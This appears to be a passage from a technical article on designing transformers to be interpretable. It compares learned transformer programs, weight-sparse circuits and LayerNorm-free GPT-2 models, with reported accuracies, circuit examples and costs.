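*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps the separate variables but lets training find the program. Each variable has k possible values and its own block of k dimensions. A typical head picks one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value, attends to exactly one token, and writes its result to a new block. An MLP layer reads two variables, so a table with k² rows describes it completely. These choices are probabilistic during training. At the end, the most likely ones become fixed, and a script converts the network into a Python program that gives the same outputs.

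In one task, the network sees alternating letters and numbers, such as a1b2b2a, and has to give the number that followed the last letter earlier on, which here is 1. Training produced an induction head:

| Head | Query | Key | Value | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first layer | position | position | token | the previous token |
| second layer | token | the first head's output | token | the answer |

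This network made no mistakes on the test set. Friedman and colleagues also trained larger networks on seven standard RASP tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and up to 8 for the others:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| reverse a sequence | 99.8% |
| count how often each token occurs | 100% |
| count how many different tokens occur equally often | 98.4% |
| sort a sequence | 99.8% |
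| list the tokens by frequency | 75.7% |
| check one kind of bracket | 99.3% |
| check two kinds of bracket | 99.1% |

The results were much worse on larger versions of these tasks, with sequences of up to 16 tokens and a vocabulary of 16. The gap to ordinary transformers exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest case.

On real text, the networks scored 76.1 at finding names in news articles, against 70.5 for small ordinary transformers, and were at most 3 points behind the transformers on four text classification tasks. However, a method that ignores word order came within about 1 point of the networks on three of the four, so those tasks hardly show whether the modules can combine information.

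The poor results on longer sequences seem to come from training rather than from the separation itself. A network with two layers and one head per layer could reverse sequences of any length, but training from a random start reached only about 24% accuracy on sequences of up to 16 tokens. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention patterns and the choice of variables by hand and trained the rest, accuracy rose to between 81% and 99.9%.

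Scaling up would also require a much wider stream, because each head needs its own block. If each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads wrote a variable with 64 values, and the token and position had 64 values each, the stream would need 146 × 64 = 9,344 dimensions instead of 768, before counting the MLP layers.

The footprints in such networks are exact and easy to read off. Standard tools for analysing programs also work on these networks. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that translates them into formulas for the solver Z3. But knowing what a module reads does not explain why its rule works. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, one head uses a rule of thumb that no programmer would write, checking for a 1 at early positions and for a 4 at later ones.

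### Making most weights zero

Weight sparsity restricts the network less and lets training determine which connections to keep. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They reduced the share they kept over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

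Most of these models have 8 layers and a stream with 2,048 entries, or channels. A neuron with four input weights and four output weights would have at least 2,040 channels in its frame. But the models still use normalisation, so each neuron responds slightly to the whole stream.

Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. A circuit here is a set of neurons and channels, together with the nonzero weights between them. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average value on ordinary text. For the same loss on a task, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predict code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on that task.

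The simplest example closes a string in Python. If the string opens with a double quote after a bracket, the model has to close it with a double quote, and likewise for single quotes. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

| Component | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| a neuron in the first MLP layer | the opening token | channel 985, positive for either kind of quote |
| another neuron in that layer | the opening token | channel 460, positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
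| head 82 in layer 10 | channel 985 as key, channel 460 as value | the matching closing quote |

The head's query is essentially constant. Channel 985 makes the head attend to the opening quote, and channel 460 determines what it copies from there.

This circuit uses two neurons and two parts of the head, which together have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues think one could understand such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets, in which six channels have 283 connections and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217.

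The bracket circuit is also vulnerable to irrelevant text. One head averages a bracket detector's output over the whole context and writes the result, which indicates how deeply the list is nested, to channel 1249. A long list lowers the average, so the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit and confirmed it in the full model. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake. Separate channels do not prevent this interference, which occurs because the attention weights must add up to 1.

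### Are the sparse circuits real?

Whether a circuit counts as doing a task depends on the test, unlike whether a weight is zero, which is a property of the network itself. Freezing every node outside the circuit at its average value tests the circuit with only one frame, whereas the frame rule requires the same result with every permitted frame. Gao and colleagues tried a stricter test, in which the nodes outside the circuit could take any value they have on ordinary text, and found it much harder to pass.

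*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a replication of the main results on three natural-language tasks, including matching a pronoun to a name. It also gives four lines of evidence that the circuits do not reflect how the full model works. This evidence counts against the circuits as explanations, but it does not affect which channels each neuron can read or write.

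A component with few connections doesn't necessarily have a simple role either. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rule was reliable on the new text.

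| Model | Share of nonzero weights |
|---|---|
| sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| dense model with the same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights have no such rule.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when multiplying dense blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its other circuits. Gao and colleagues therefore think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the best language models.

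They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models, with about 416 million weights, to predict steps in Lean proofs. At most 90% of those weights are zero, so an average neuron still reads from and writes to at least about 205 of the 2,048 channels.

To partly work around this drawback, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a string with the other type of quote. This helps to interpret the ordinary model, but its components still have large, overlapping footprints.

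### Taking normalisation out

Normalisation makes every component depend on the length of the whole stream vector. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed this dependence from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the variable divisor with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. Doing this everywhere at once ruins the model, so they changed one place at a time and briefly trained the model after each change. They also added a term to the training objective that kept the vectors at different tokens similar in length.

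The table compares the results with whichever model did better, the original or a copy that had the same amount of extra training but kept its normalisation. The extra training used OpenWebText. The Pile is a broader collection, used here without texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Rise in loss, OpenWebText | Rise in loss, filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.07 | 0.09 |
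| GPT-2 medium | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A rise of 0.1 means that the probability of the correct token is typically about 10% lower. On the unfiltered Pile, however, the average loss of GPT-2 XL rose from 2.4 to 130. The median hardly changed, so the damage comes from a few texts on which the model is confidently wrong. A safety argument based on the average loss on ordinary text would not have covered these texts.

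With a fixed divisor, a single neuron has an exact frame again. GPT-2 still subtracts the average entry, but this only changes the direction that the neuron reads. For r = (1, 0, 0, 0), the new direction is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Take the stream (2, 0, 0, 0) and add (0, 2, −2, 0), which is perpendicular to that direction:

| | Reading before | Reading after |
|---|---|---|
| with normalisation | 1.73 | 0.90 |
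| with a fixed divisor of 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Baroni and colleagues found a similar improvement in a common method for estimating each head's direct contribution to the prediction. The method treats the normalisation divisor as constant. Its average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small, and zero in the model without normalisation, because the direct contributions there add up.

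But the components still read and write overlapping directions, and attention weights still add up to 1. A second method, which estimates the effect of changing an activation in an earlier layer, did not become more accurate. Its errors probably come mainly from attention and the neurons, which remain nonlinear.

### Comparing the four approaches

| Approach | Guaranteed by construction | Only measured | Largest model | Performance lost |
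|---|---|---|---|---|
| compiled programs | exact directions for every component | whether a compressed version works in the same way | small hand-written programs | none on the task, but cannot produce a language model |
| learned programs | exact slots for every module | accuracy, and whether the rules make sense | 3 layers with 8 heads each | little on short inputs, over 50 points in the hardest case |
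| sparse weights | which channels a component can read or write, apart from normalisation | which parts a task needs, and what they mean | 416 million weights, 90% of them zero | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power for equal ability |
| no normalisation | no interference through the length of the vector | loss, and how far footprints overlap | GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights | 0.03 to 0.10 in loss on filtered text, and extreme errors on a few other texts |

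Only the removal of normalisation has worked on an ordinary language model at modest cost, and it separates the least.

### Does the sharing just move elsewhere?

A network may need some sharing to do its job. If so, forbidding it in one place could simply move it to another.

This has happened in some of these models. In the learned programs, each module writes to its own slot, but a final classifier reads all the slots and adds up their contributions to each answer. The sorting head that looks for a 1 only makes certain answers more likely, so explaining any one answer can still involve the whole network.

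Gao and colleagues added a dense table to their sparse models so that the sparse weights would not have to store which token usually follows which. The sparse model trained on simple stories has a dense output layer, which recovers some of the lost performance. Within the sparse part, concepts are often still spread across several nodes that also have other functions. Gao and colleagues also warn that merging seemingly redundant nodes, as they did in the bracket circuit, can hide superposition if done carelessly.

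Small footprints can also add up to a large one. Suppose each of 8,192 neurons in a layer reads four of the 2,048 channels and writes to four. On average, 16 neurons then read each channel, and together they can change up to 64 channels. After two layers, one altered channel could have affected the whole stream. Zero weights limit what a neuron can do directly, but a circuit's footprint includes everything that reaches it through other components.

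Despite this objection, the circuits in sparse models are smaller at the same level of performance, and the sharing that remains is sometimes easier to reason about. For example, the dense table depends only on the most recent token, so we know its footprint exactly.

When Baroni and colleagues removed normalisation, the network lost a useful form of sharing that nothing fully replaced. In GPT-2 medium, certain "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer affect the predictions by changing the divisor, which changes the scores of all tokens at once. With a fixed divisor, these neurons had no effect, and the model became overconfident. More training did not close the gap in loss.
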